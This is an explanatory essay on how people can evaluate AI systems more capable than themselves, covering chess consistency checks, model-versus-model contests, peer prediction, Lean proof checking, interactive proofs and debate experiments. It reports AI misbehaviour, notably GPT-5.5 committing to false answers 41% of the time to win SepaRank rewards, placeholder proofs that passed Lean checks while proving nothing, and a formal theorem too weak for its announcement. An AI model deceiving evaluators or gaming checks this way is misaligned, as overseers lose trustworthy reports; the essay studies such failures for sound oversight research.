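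A rating also doesn't measure how useful winning is. A parent teaching a child chess may want a game the child can almost win, and a stronger program is no more useful for that. Sometimes selecting a program for wins makes it a worse adviser. The post on Stockfish shows a position in which White has extra pieces but cannot break through Black's defence. A human can easily see that it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White. A commenter explains that methods exist for detecting such positions, called fortresses, but any change to Stockfish must first be tested in games against itself, and fortress detection has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. Someone analysing a fortress might prefer a weaker program that recognised it, even though that program would have a lower rating.

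### Finding errors in a superhuman player

A game's result depends on all the moves in it, so it is hard to judge a single move by the result. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human professional would play it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and the move became famous as an example of machine creativity. But like Deep Blue's record, the win is better evidence of the player's strength than of the move's quality, because AlphaGo was strong enough to win even after a mediocre move.

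Evaluators can find some of a superhuman chess program's mistakes without knowing the right moves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests a chess program on pairs of positions that must have the same value. If the program values them differently, at least one of its evaluations is wrong. For example, rotating the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and no castling. The value also shouldn't change when a player makes the only legal move.

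Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human. It evaluates positions on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), where 0 is a draw.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation changed by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
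| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), turning the board changed the evaluation by more than half the distance between a draw and a win. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to force mate. A beginner could not have found the refutation but can see that the two estimates conflict.

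Leela's failures fell slowly as it used more computation. Searching eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random sampling did. Stockfish also failed some checks of every kind.

A program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four checks and be useless, so passing them would not show that a program was right. Such checks also cannot show which of two conflicting evaluations is wrong. Improving one type of consistency does not necessarily improve another. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast events and found that prompting it to consider each question together with its opposite cut the share of serious contradictions between the two from 10.9% to 2.9%. But serious disagreements between different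 wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

An opponent can also search for weaknesses. Fluri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple strategies defeated the particular superhuman Go programs they were designed against. Such results fit poorly with ratings, which assume that strength can be measured on a single scale. If a specialised program beats the champion but loses to players the champion beats easily, no single rating can predict all its results.

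### Puzzles with a referee

Most tasks have no equivalent of checkmate, and Manheim concludes that the chess method fails outside competitive domains. Some researchers have responded by turning other tasks into contests. They cite a 1535 duel in which mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, while Fior solved none of his.

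In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had 18 language models duel by setting each other puzzles. One model writes a short computer program that accepts some inputs and rejects others, then supplies an input it should accept. If that input fails, the opponent scores. Otherwise the opponent must find an accepted input, and the puzzle's writer scores if the opponent cannot. Running the program shows whether an input is accepted, so the referee needs no mathematical ability. The resulting ratings broadly agreed with expert-written tests (correlations of 0.69 to 0.84), but they put GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 about 300 points apart, while two of those tests scored them nearly level. Writing puzzles was much harder than solving them. Puzzle writers won only about 16% of their rounds and failed their own puzzle in 28%.

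A contest in which models set each other questions can become harder as the models improve. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote mathematics problems and solved each other's. Of the problems written by the two newest models, 27.6% defeated at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems. But mathematical answers can be disputed, so the contest needed a referee with some mathematical ability. When any solver disagreed with the problem's author, GPT-5.4 checked whether the problem was sound and decided which answer was correct. GPT-5.4 was also a contestant and came out as the best solver. If it made the same mistake as referee and as contestant, the mistake could count as a correct answer.

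Even a perfect referee cannot stop a puzzle's author from using secret information. A model can multiply two large prime numbers and ask its opponent to recover them from the product, without having solved that problem itself. In *The Token Games*, puzzles based on cryptography were among the hardest for outside models to solve, and the strongest models favoured them when writing puzzles. However, 95% of valid puzzles were solved, either by the opponent or by the author starting again without its notes. Henniger and Poesia interpret the other 5% as genuinely difficult, but puzzles that depended on a secret could also have gone unsolved.

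### SepaRank: rewarding questions that divide a panel

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, propose a contest without a referee, called SepaRank. It works as follows.

1. One model, the proposer, writes a yes/no question and commits to an answer, which the others cannot see.
2. Each model on a panel of solvers states the probability that the committed answer is yes.
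3. The proposer earns more the further apart the solvers' probabilities are. Its reward is four times their variance, which gives a number between 0 and 1.
4. Each solver's penalty is the squared difference between its probability and the committed answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

With the squared penalty, a solver does best on average by stating its real belief. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the answer is yes, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1. In general, if it believes the probability is q and states p, its expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

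One question from the trial was whether −2^2^3, in standard notation without further parentheses, equals −256. It does, because 2³ is 8, 2⁸ is 256, and the minus sign applies last. Suppose the five solvers gave these invented probabilities:

| Solver | Probability of yes | Penalty if the proposer committed to yes | Penalty if it committed to no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
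| C | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The average probability is 0.6. The squared distances from it add up to 0.56, so the variance is 0.112 and the proposer earns 0.448, whichever answer it committed to. If it committed to yes, the solvers that understood the notation do best. But if it committed to the false answer, the solver that was most wrong about the mathematics gets the smallest penalty.

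The variance rule is meant to stop proposers from earning anything by asking about information that only they have. If the question is "Am I thinking of an odd number?", sensible solvers all state a probability of 0.5, so the variance is zero and the proposer earns nothing. The same happens with a question about the factors of an enormous number, provided that every solver knows it can't work them out. If one of the five solvers is overconfident and states 1, the proposer earns 0.16. In the trial, GPT-4o-mini remained confident even though it was on the wrong side 40% of the time. Its average penalty was 0.388, compared with the 0.25 it would have received by always answering 0.5.

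### The SepaRank trial

Han and colleagues ran ten games of 20 rounds each with 11 models from five companies. In each round, every model proposed one question to five of the others. The researchers put each model's results as proposer and solver on a common scale, then averaged them to get its score. In one version, the proposers wrote questions in ordinary language. In the other, they wrote short programs, and the question was whether the program would return 1.

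GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o-mini came last. The scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on existing tests. Correlations with individual tests ranged from 0.61 to 0.95, and the correlation with Humanity's Last Exam was 0.90. The researchers caution that there were few games and that the uncertainties are wide. To save money, they also ran the models with little or no reasoning, which they suspect is why Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly.

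The researchers could compare each commitment with what the program returned. The two matched 87% of the time, but proposals with a false commitment earned 2.4 times as much as honest ones. Since the commitment doesn't enter the reward directly, the higher reward must come from how the solvers reacted or from differences between the questions. Han and colleagues suggest that the panel disagreed because some solvers worked out what the program would return while others expected a trick. GPT-5.5, the winner, was the least honest proposer. According to a summary by the website arxiviq, it committed to a false answer 41% of the time, sometimes reusing a program for which it had earlier committed to the true answer.

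In another experiment, solvers could reason at length and see who had written each question. After one proposer asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to no, Qwen 3.7-Max answered 0.5 to that proposer's later questions. Because another proposer kept asking whether the year was 2025 and always committed to yes, Kimi K2.7 predicted yes regardless of the date. These strategies are sensible, and predicting other agents takes intelligence, but they have little to do with the correct answers to the questions.

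Running each program and scoring solvers against the real output would remove much of the incentive to mislead. But it would require a referee again, and questions in ordinary language may have no program to run. Every model could also see which earlier ordinary-language questions had divided the panel, and arxiviq reports that the share of duplicates rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

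### Letting the contestants mark each other

Models can also grade each other's answers. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. The models weren't told who had written each answer, and the ranking excluded the scores they gave themselves. The researchers then repeated the scoring on questions with known answers to check whether the scores matched accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.90 for peer scores and 0.54 for the models' scores of their own answers. On school mathematics problems, the peer correlation was 0.87.

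The marks also depended on the judge as well as the quality of the answer. Most models rated their own answers higher than their peers did, and some judges were much harsher than others. Averaging over the panel reduces these individual biases, but it cannot remove a mistake that the whole panel shares. Margalit and colleagues accept that a group could agree and still be wrong.

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps predict other contestants' answers, so nobody has to judge whether it is good. In the version in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a weak model estimates the probability of another contestant's answer before and after seeing yours. Your score is the rise in the logarithm of that probability. If your answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, you score ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If it has no effect, you score zero. The idea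 is that someone who understands a hard problem can often foresee how others will go wrong, so informative answers help the weak model predict the others.

The results are evidence against the claim that a judge must be as capable as what it judges. When models judged answers in the usual way, they did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the size difference was more than a hundredfold, and it resisted deception better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty is a stable strategy, meaning that no contestant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The simplest proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely, and a second instead assumes a large and varied pool of models.

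In this proof, a model is honest if it reports what it believes. If every model has learned the same misconception, each can honestly report it, and their answers will predict one another very well. The method also needs contestants whose answers are worth predicting. It is less clear how the method would treat a system that gives, without explanation, an answer no other model could have reached, since that answer might do little to help the weak model predict what the others will write.

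### Scores above human level

Han and colleagues designed SepaRank to measure systems beyond human ability. The main evidence that it measures ability at all is its agreement with human-written tests, but that agreement covers only the range in which those tests still work. Grandmasters' grades would also have agreed with game results for decades, then failed when programs surpassed the grandmasters. The 11 models also ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, and across a range that wide, almost any measure that improves with general ability will produce a high correlation. A stricter test would compare models that existing benchmarks cannot separate and check the ranking against harder questions that had been held back, as the saturation study did.

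Extending the ranking upwards also assumes there is one ability to rank. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against placing all intelligent beings on a single scale, because even the most capable AI systems may fail at tasks that look easy. If that is right, the winner of a contest is the best at whatever the contestants chose to ask about, but may not be the best at other work.

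SepaRank's rules also limit what a much stronger system can gain. Suppose it knows that a drug works, while everyone else is 95% sure that it doesn't. As a proposer, it earns nothing for asking about the drug, because the panel members agree with each other. As a solver, it gets a large penalty for stating the truth if the proposer has committed to the common but wrong answer. It could still do well by predicting what the others believe, which might show its intelligence, but it would earn nothing for knowing that the drug works until another contestant began to suspect so too. Han and colleagues propose choosing the strongest models for the panel more often, so that proposers try to divide the leaders. This helps if the leaders are close together, but not if one system has no near rivals.

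A question that divides a panel is not necessarily useful, since a badly worded question can divide it as well as a deep one can. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) scores questions by how well they separate skilled people from computers, and warns that ambiguous questions can inflate this score. It therefore checks whether highly skilled people disagree about a question, but that check becomes unreliable once the questions are too hard for them.

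SepaRank can penalise useful work. Programmers generally want code that readers can understand, but a proposer scores nothing for a program that every solver understands. Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-lowest penalty as a solver of programs but finished fifth overall because it scored so little as a proposer. Of the programs it wrote, 92% contained explanatory comments and 70% described the computation as it went along, so the solvers could easily tell what each program would return.

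## Computer-checked proofs

The referee in *The Token Games* could judge puzzles it couldn't solve because it only had to run short programs. Mathematicians have a more powerful referee of the same kind, the proof checker, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. It doesn't need to be able to find a proof to check it, and it can check proofs that nobody could read. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a proof of 43.1 million lines, which would take a person more than sixteen months to read at one line a second without stopping. The checker accepted every step, and it would apply the same test to a proof that no human could have found.

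### How Lean checks a proof

Cureton and colleagues used Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Programmers give each piece of data a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the computer rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type.

Suppose we have a proof that n is divisible by 4, and another proof that any number divisible by 4 is even. The second works like a function that takes a proof that a number is divisible by 4 and returns a proof that the number is even. Applying it to the first proof gives a proof that n is even. Lean only has to confirm that the first proof has the type the function requires. If we had supplied a proof that n is divisible by 3, the types would not match and Lean would reject the step.

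People rarely write these proof objects by hand. They write instructions, or have a language model write them, and other parts of Lean turn the instructions into a finished object. Those parts don't have to be reliable, because a small program called the kernel then checks the whole object. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel's verdict depends only on the object, regardless of how the author found the proof or whether the author is trying to deceive the reader. Language models that graded strong solvers often missed plausible mistakes, but how plausible a proof looks does not affect the kernel's verdict.

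The kernel can have faults of its own. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that lets a kernel accept an invalid proof. One protection is to check the same proof with several independently written programs, since an invalid proof would have to exploit a fault in every one of them to be accepted. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* describes one such checker with a core of just over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports, which is short enough for a programmer to read in full.

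Checking a long proof can still take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to examine the 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the check worked only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Checking a matrix product with coin tosses

Lean's kernel has to go through the whole proof, but for some tasks an evaluator can do far less work than the system it is checking. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a famous example in the 1970s, which involves multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices gives a third with a million entries. The schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each entry, or a billion in total.

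Suppose a system that we don't trust claims that the product of A and B is C. Freivalds' test works as follows.

1. Toss a coin 1,000 times and write the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final columns differ.

If C is correct, the columns always match, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. The test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, and each time takes a million multiplications, so the whole test takes about three million.

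A small example shows how the check can miss an error. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system gives the last entry as 51. If r is (1, 1), multiplying it by B and then by A gives (41, 93), while multiplying it by the claimed product gives (41, 94), so we reject the claim. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and we miss the error because the zero in r removes the second column, which contains it.

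A single test misses an error at most half the time. Suppose every coin has been tossed except the one for a column containing a wrong entry. That last coin decides whether the entry's error counts towards its row's total. The totals for heads and tails are therefore wrong by different amounts, so at most one can be right, and at least one of the two equally likely results reveals the error. The chance that twenty independent tests all miss it is at most one in 2²⁰, about one in a million. Together they take 60 million multiplications, about 6% of the work of calculating the product.

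The system must commit to C before it learns r, because otherwise it could hide mistakes in the columns that r's zeros remove. As long as the coin flips stay secret until then, greater intelligence gives the system no advantage, because it doesn't help predict a fair coin.

### Questioning a prover with unlimited power

In Freivalds' test, the evaluator receives one answer and checks it alone. In an *interactive proof*, the evaluator can ask follow-up questions. This evaluator, called the verifier, has limited time and a supply of random numbers, and it questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but may be lying. The class IP contains the yes/no problems for which some method of questioning lets an honest prover convince the verifier when the answer is yes, but gives any prover at most a very small chance of doing so when the answer is no.

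PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, building on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan for checking claims about sums with enormous numbers of terms.

A small sum illustrates their method. Let x and y each be 0 or 1. The expression x + y − xy equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its sum over all four combinations is 3. Suppose a lying prover claims the total is 4.

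The verifier asks the prover to add up the two cases of y while leaving x as an unknown. The true answer is x + 1. The verifier then checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total. The true answer gives 1 + 2 = 3, so a lying prover that claimed a total of 4 has to send something else, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4 and passes the check.

Next, the verifier picks a random value for x from a large range, say 5. The liar's formula gives 11 there and the true one gives 6, so the liar now has to defend another false claim, with one unknown fewer. The two formulas describe straight lines that cross only at x = 0, so the liar would have been left with a true claim only if the verifier had picked 0. With x fixed at 5, the verifier can do the remaining sum itself. It gets 5 for y = 0 and 1 for y = 1, which adds up to 6 rather than 11, so it knows the liar's claim is false.

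With eighty unknowns, there are 2⁸⁰ combinations to add up, but the verifier needs only about eighty rounds of questions. Longer expressions produce curves instead of straight lines. Two curves can cross more often than two lines, so the verifier picks its random values from a larger range.

PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP. It includes deciding who wins under perfect play in many board games, on boards of any size, if the number of moves is limited. An all-powerful player could therefore convince a beginner that a position is won, even if the beginner couldn't find the winning moves or live long enough to go through every line of play. This would be impossible if the strong claim were true.

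Since the two classes are equal, no method of questioning a single prover works for a problem outside PSPACE, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The honest prover may also need more computation than any real system has, however intelligent. And the theorem only covers questions with an exact mathematical definition, so it doesn't apply to "Will this medicine suit the bus driver?" AI researchers have still borrowed the idea for debates in which two systems argue before a weaker judge.

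### Is checking easier than producing in general?

Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation extends these examples to work of all kinds. Wei calls this difference in difficulty the "asymmetry of verification" and derives from it a "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Wei adds that people can increase the asymmetry by preparing, for example by writing a program's tests first.

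In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth disputes the general principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Wentworth argues that people who believe it usually have problems in NP in mind, so their evidence covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is Turing's halting problem, since it is easier to write a program that eventually stops than to tell whether a given program will.

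Wentworth is right about the general principle, as some of Wei's own examples show. The practical question is how much of the work people want from AI resembles sudoku, which cannot be determined by proving a theorem.

The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator can accept only programs that come with a proof that they stop. For a program that counts down from ten to zero, for instance, the proof is that the counter keeps shrinking until it reaches zero, which is easy to check. This policy requires more work from the system, and the evaluator has to reject good programs whose authors cannot prove that they stop. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recommends a similar policy for AI systems that do consequential reasoning. They would have to put the claims on which a decision depends into a form that a machine can check, instead of offering a persuasive explanation.

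Theoretical physics has examples of both easy and hard checking. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in physics, describes a test by the physicist Suvrat Raju of 50 unpublished research problems, each about a day's work for a leading specialist. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and found hidden mistakes in several of the human answers. The physicists had missed these mistakes but could recognise them once the model pointed them out, as Leike would predict. But one researcher has used the model to develop a new approach to quantum gravity, which neither an experiment nor a proof checker can currently test.

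### Does the formal statement mean what people think it means?

A proof checker certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its readers think it means. Xena illustrates this with two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

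Nobody could prove this version, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake. A formal statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it may be easy to prove and the checker will accept the proof. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of famous problems with notes on their defects, contains an example. Its statement that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists does not tie the mathematical objects to Yang–Mills theory or to relativity, so a two-dimensional toy model satisfies it.

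The classification of finite simple groups shows how much a person may have to read to check a formal statement. The theorem lists every such group, including 26 exceptional ones that fit no general pattern. According to Xena, the definitions behind the Lean statement take up about 5,600 lines, and its author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked those of the exceptional groups. The successful proof is the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, because if one of the groups were wrongly defined, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. This reasoning does not apply to a statement that only claims something exists, because a mistaken definition can make such a claim easier to prove.

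Formal code sometimes proves less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did. Lean code is still worth having, since a sign error led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which had Lean code.

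An author can also leave gaps inside a proof. Park describes two attempts to write a Lean version of an AI's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the first, an automated system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the type check but proved nothing. The second was complete only because it openly assumed two deep theorems. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, but a person has to decide whether they are acceptable. Google DeepMind warns that Lean has checked the proofs in its *Formal Papers* collection, but that people still need to verify whether the statements match the original papers.

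### The quantum Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists received an unusually thorough check of this kind. In 1954 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes three of the four fundamental forces. In 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a physicist explains that researchers had well-tested approximations and simulations, but nobody had defined the exact quantum theory by axioms and proved that anything satisfies them. Doing so is the first half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The second half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November 2026.

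OpenAI announced the result on 26 October 2026 but gave the proof to five experts instead of publishing it. David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on Yang–Mills theory, chaired the committee. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had written the problem's official description with Edward Witten (Jaffe and Witten, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*). OpenAI asked the experts to understand and verify the proof, explain it, check what it drew from earlier work and decide how to release it, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026).

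Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that by 3 November the committee was checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean version matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the 1,147-page informal version. The committee did not need to check the formal proof for invalid steps, because the computer had already done so.

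In their report of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues on the committee write that OpenAI's formal theorem was initially "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. Even a valid proof of that theorem would not have been enough to support the announcement. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. None of the five members had been able to construct the theory, but physicists had used it for decades, so the committee knew what it had to be like and could see that the original test was too easy. If a system introduced an entirely new concept, its evaluators would have no standard definition to compare it with.

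The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. This does not affect the proof's validity, which is all Lean checks, but it matters to anyone using the proof to measure intelligence. A system that supplied the central ideas has shown more ability than one that completed someone else's research programme.

A proof checker is valuable partly because anybody can run it, but while the files stayed private, only the five experts could run one on them. A group of nine mathematicians called for immediate publication, Lausson (2026) reported in *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* the day after the announcement. The committee released part of the material in early November and the rest on 25 November, marking what it had not yet assessed. It still believes a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, and cites the weak formal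 theorem as a reason.

### Important results and useful ones

A theorem can be valid and correctly stated without being worth proving. A simple program could print 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever, with a correct proof of each, so counting valid theorems would be a poor measure of intelligence. If evaluators instead choose a fixed list of open problems, all systems that solve the whole list get the same score, even if some could solve much harder problems. If systems may choose their own theorems, evaluators have to judge each theorem's importance, which a proof checker cannot do.

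Experts disagree about the importance of the Yang–Mills proof. It carries great prestige among mathematicians because it is part of a Millennium Prize problem. According to 4 gravitons, few people had worked on it because it seemed too hard and not very urgent. Huxiu reports that the proof is seen as confirming what physicists already assumed, and that AI has yet to make a generally recognised major discovery in physics.

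Checking that a proof is correct doesn't show whether it is useful. Physicists could already calculate with Yang–Mills theory, so the proof doesn't obviously change what anyone will do next. The same is true of the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* says that this problem has "no clear practical value", although forecasters use the equations to predict the weather. Uses may appear later. Park notes that the disproof of Erdős's conjecture relied on mathematics developed over about a century by people who could not have foreseen that application. An evaluator who has to score a theorem this year can't take such uses into account.

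People saw almost at once that an AI's attack on the signature scheme HAWK was useful. A digital signature proves who sent a message, and a good scheme makes forging one impossibly slow. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack by the model Claude Mythos Preview that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. If forging a signature was supposed to take 2¹²⁸ steps, halving the exponent leaves 2⁶⁴. Ten thousand computers, each doing a billion steps a second, could finish that in about three weeks, while the original task would have taken them far longer than the age of the universe.

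The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The people supervising it mainly managed the project and verified results by computation, and contributed little expertise in cryptography, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). They needed little because they had a precise target. A signature scheme comes with a claim about how much work a forgery takes, and a forgery that takes less work refutes the claim.

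HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They knew it best and had every reason to look for a mistake in the attack. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery came in time to keep it out of real systems. Anthropic published a second result on the same day, an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This attack made no production system less safe and nobody had to withdraw anything, which shows that an attack can be sound without leading to any immediate decision.

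The effect an attack could have on the HAWK decision was also limited. An attack that forged signatures in a second on a laptop would have been a greater achievement, but the designers could not have done more than withdraw the scheme.

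## Lay judges choosing between expert answers

HAWK's designers could check the attack on their scheme by calculation, but a patient whose two doctors recommend different medicines usually can't check the advice this way and must decide which doctor to believe.

### Telling a doctor from a quack

Plato takes up this problem in the *Charmides*, where Critias suggests that temperance is a kind of knowledge about knowledge, which tells people what they and others know. Socrates asks whether it would let them tell a doctor from a quack (170–171). A doctor's expertise is in health and disease, so an examiner would have to judge whether the doctor's statements about them are true and the treatments right, which nobody ignorant of medicine can do. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can recognise a doctor, just as only a fellow craftsman can recognise a master of any other craft.

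This is an early version of the argument that a judge must be as capable as what it judges. This version requires the judge to have the same kind of knowledge but not the same amount, so a mediocre doctor could expose a quack. It also overlooks results that patients can see for themselves. The bus driver can read a blood pressure cuff without knowing any medicine. Such results are weaker evidence if she might have recovered anyway, and they come too late to help her choose a doctor today.

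### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a more hopeful answer in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Goldman imagines a novice who has to choose between two disagreeing experts without being able to assess their specialist claims. The novice may still have five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
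2. the agreement of other experts
3. credentials, which record what qualified people think of each expert
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records.

Some of this evidence, such as how well an expert argues, would be worth much less if the expert were an AI system that knew more than any human. A novice who can't follow the medicine may still notice that one doctor answered every objection while the other ignored several. Goldman accepts that the first doctor may simply be better at debating. A system that argued better than any human could look as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right.

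Agreement among experts only helps a lay judge if the experts reach their views independently. Suppose a yes/no question is equally likely to have either answer, and each expert is right 80% of the time. One expert's "yes" makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of yes. If two more experts work independently and also say yes, the odds rise to 64 to 1. But if they only repeat the first expert's answer, the odds stay at 4 to 1. On questions that no human can answer, the other experts would have to be AI systems too. Developers train many of these on similar data, so agreement among three models may be little better evidence than one model's answer.

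Credentials have the same limit as answer keys. A medical licence is evidence of competence because other doctors set the examination, but human examiners could certify a system's competence only up to their own level.

We could still learn something about a system's interests, because its developer knows what the training rewarded, even if not exactly what the system learned. We should be as cautious with a system rewarded for pleasing its users as we would be with a salesperson on commission.

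Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence for deciding whom to trust. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether an astronomer's prediction was right. This check works equally well if the astronomer is a machine that no human could match. But a track record covers only questions whose answers eventually became visible, and it may mislead if the next question is of a different kind.

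### Judges who have not read the story

Researchers have recreated the novice's problem in the laboratory, using questions whose answers they know. In an early test, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) had people work on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did much better than they did alone, and better than the model alone, so they must have rejected at least some of its bad advice.

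A single adviser can leave out whatever doesn't suit its case. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. Their proposal is related to interactive proofs.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate between two copies of a language model. Both copies read a science-fiction story, typically about 5,000 words long. A judge who had not read the story had to choose between the right answer to a question about it and a tempting wrong one. Each copy defended one answer for three rounds, using at most 150 words per round. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that actually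 appeared in it. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

| Help the judge received | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Model judges that could read the story were right about 92% of the time, so debate recovered well over half of the accuracy that model judges lost by not reading it. The human judges also had some idea of when they were likely to be wrong. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, about 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them.

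Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and having another model pick the most convincing. This lowered the judges' accuracy when they heard from a single adviser, because it helped the wrong answer more than the right one, but it raised their accuracy when advisers debated. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by picking poor quotations. Stronger debaters might therefore lead to better verdicts even with the same judges.

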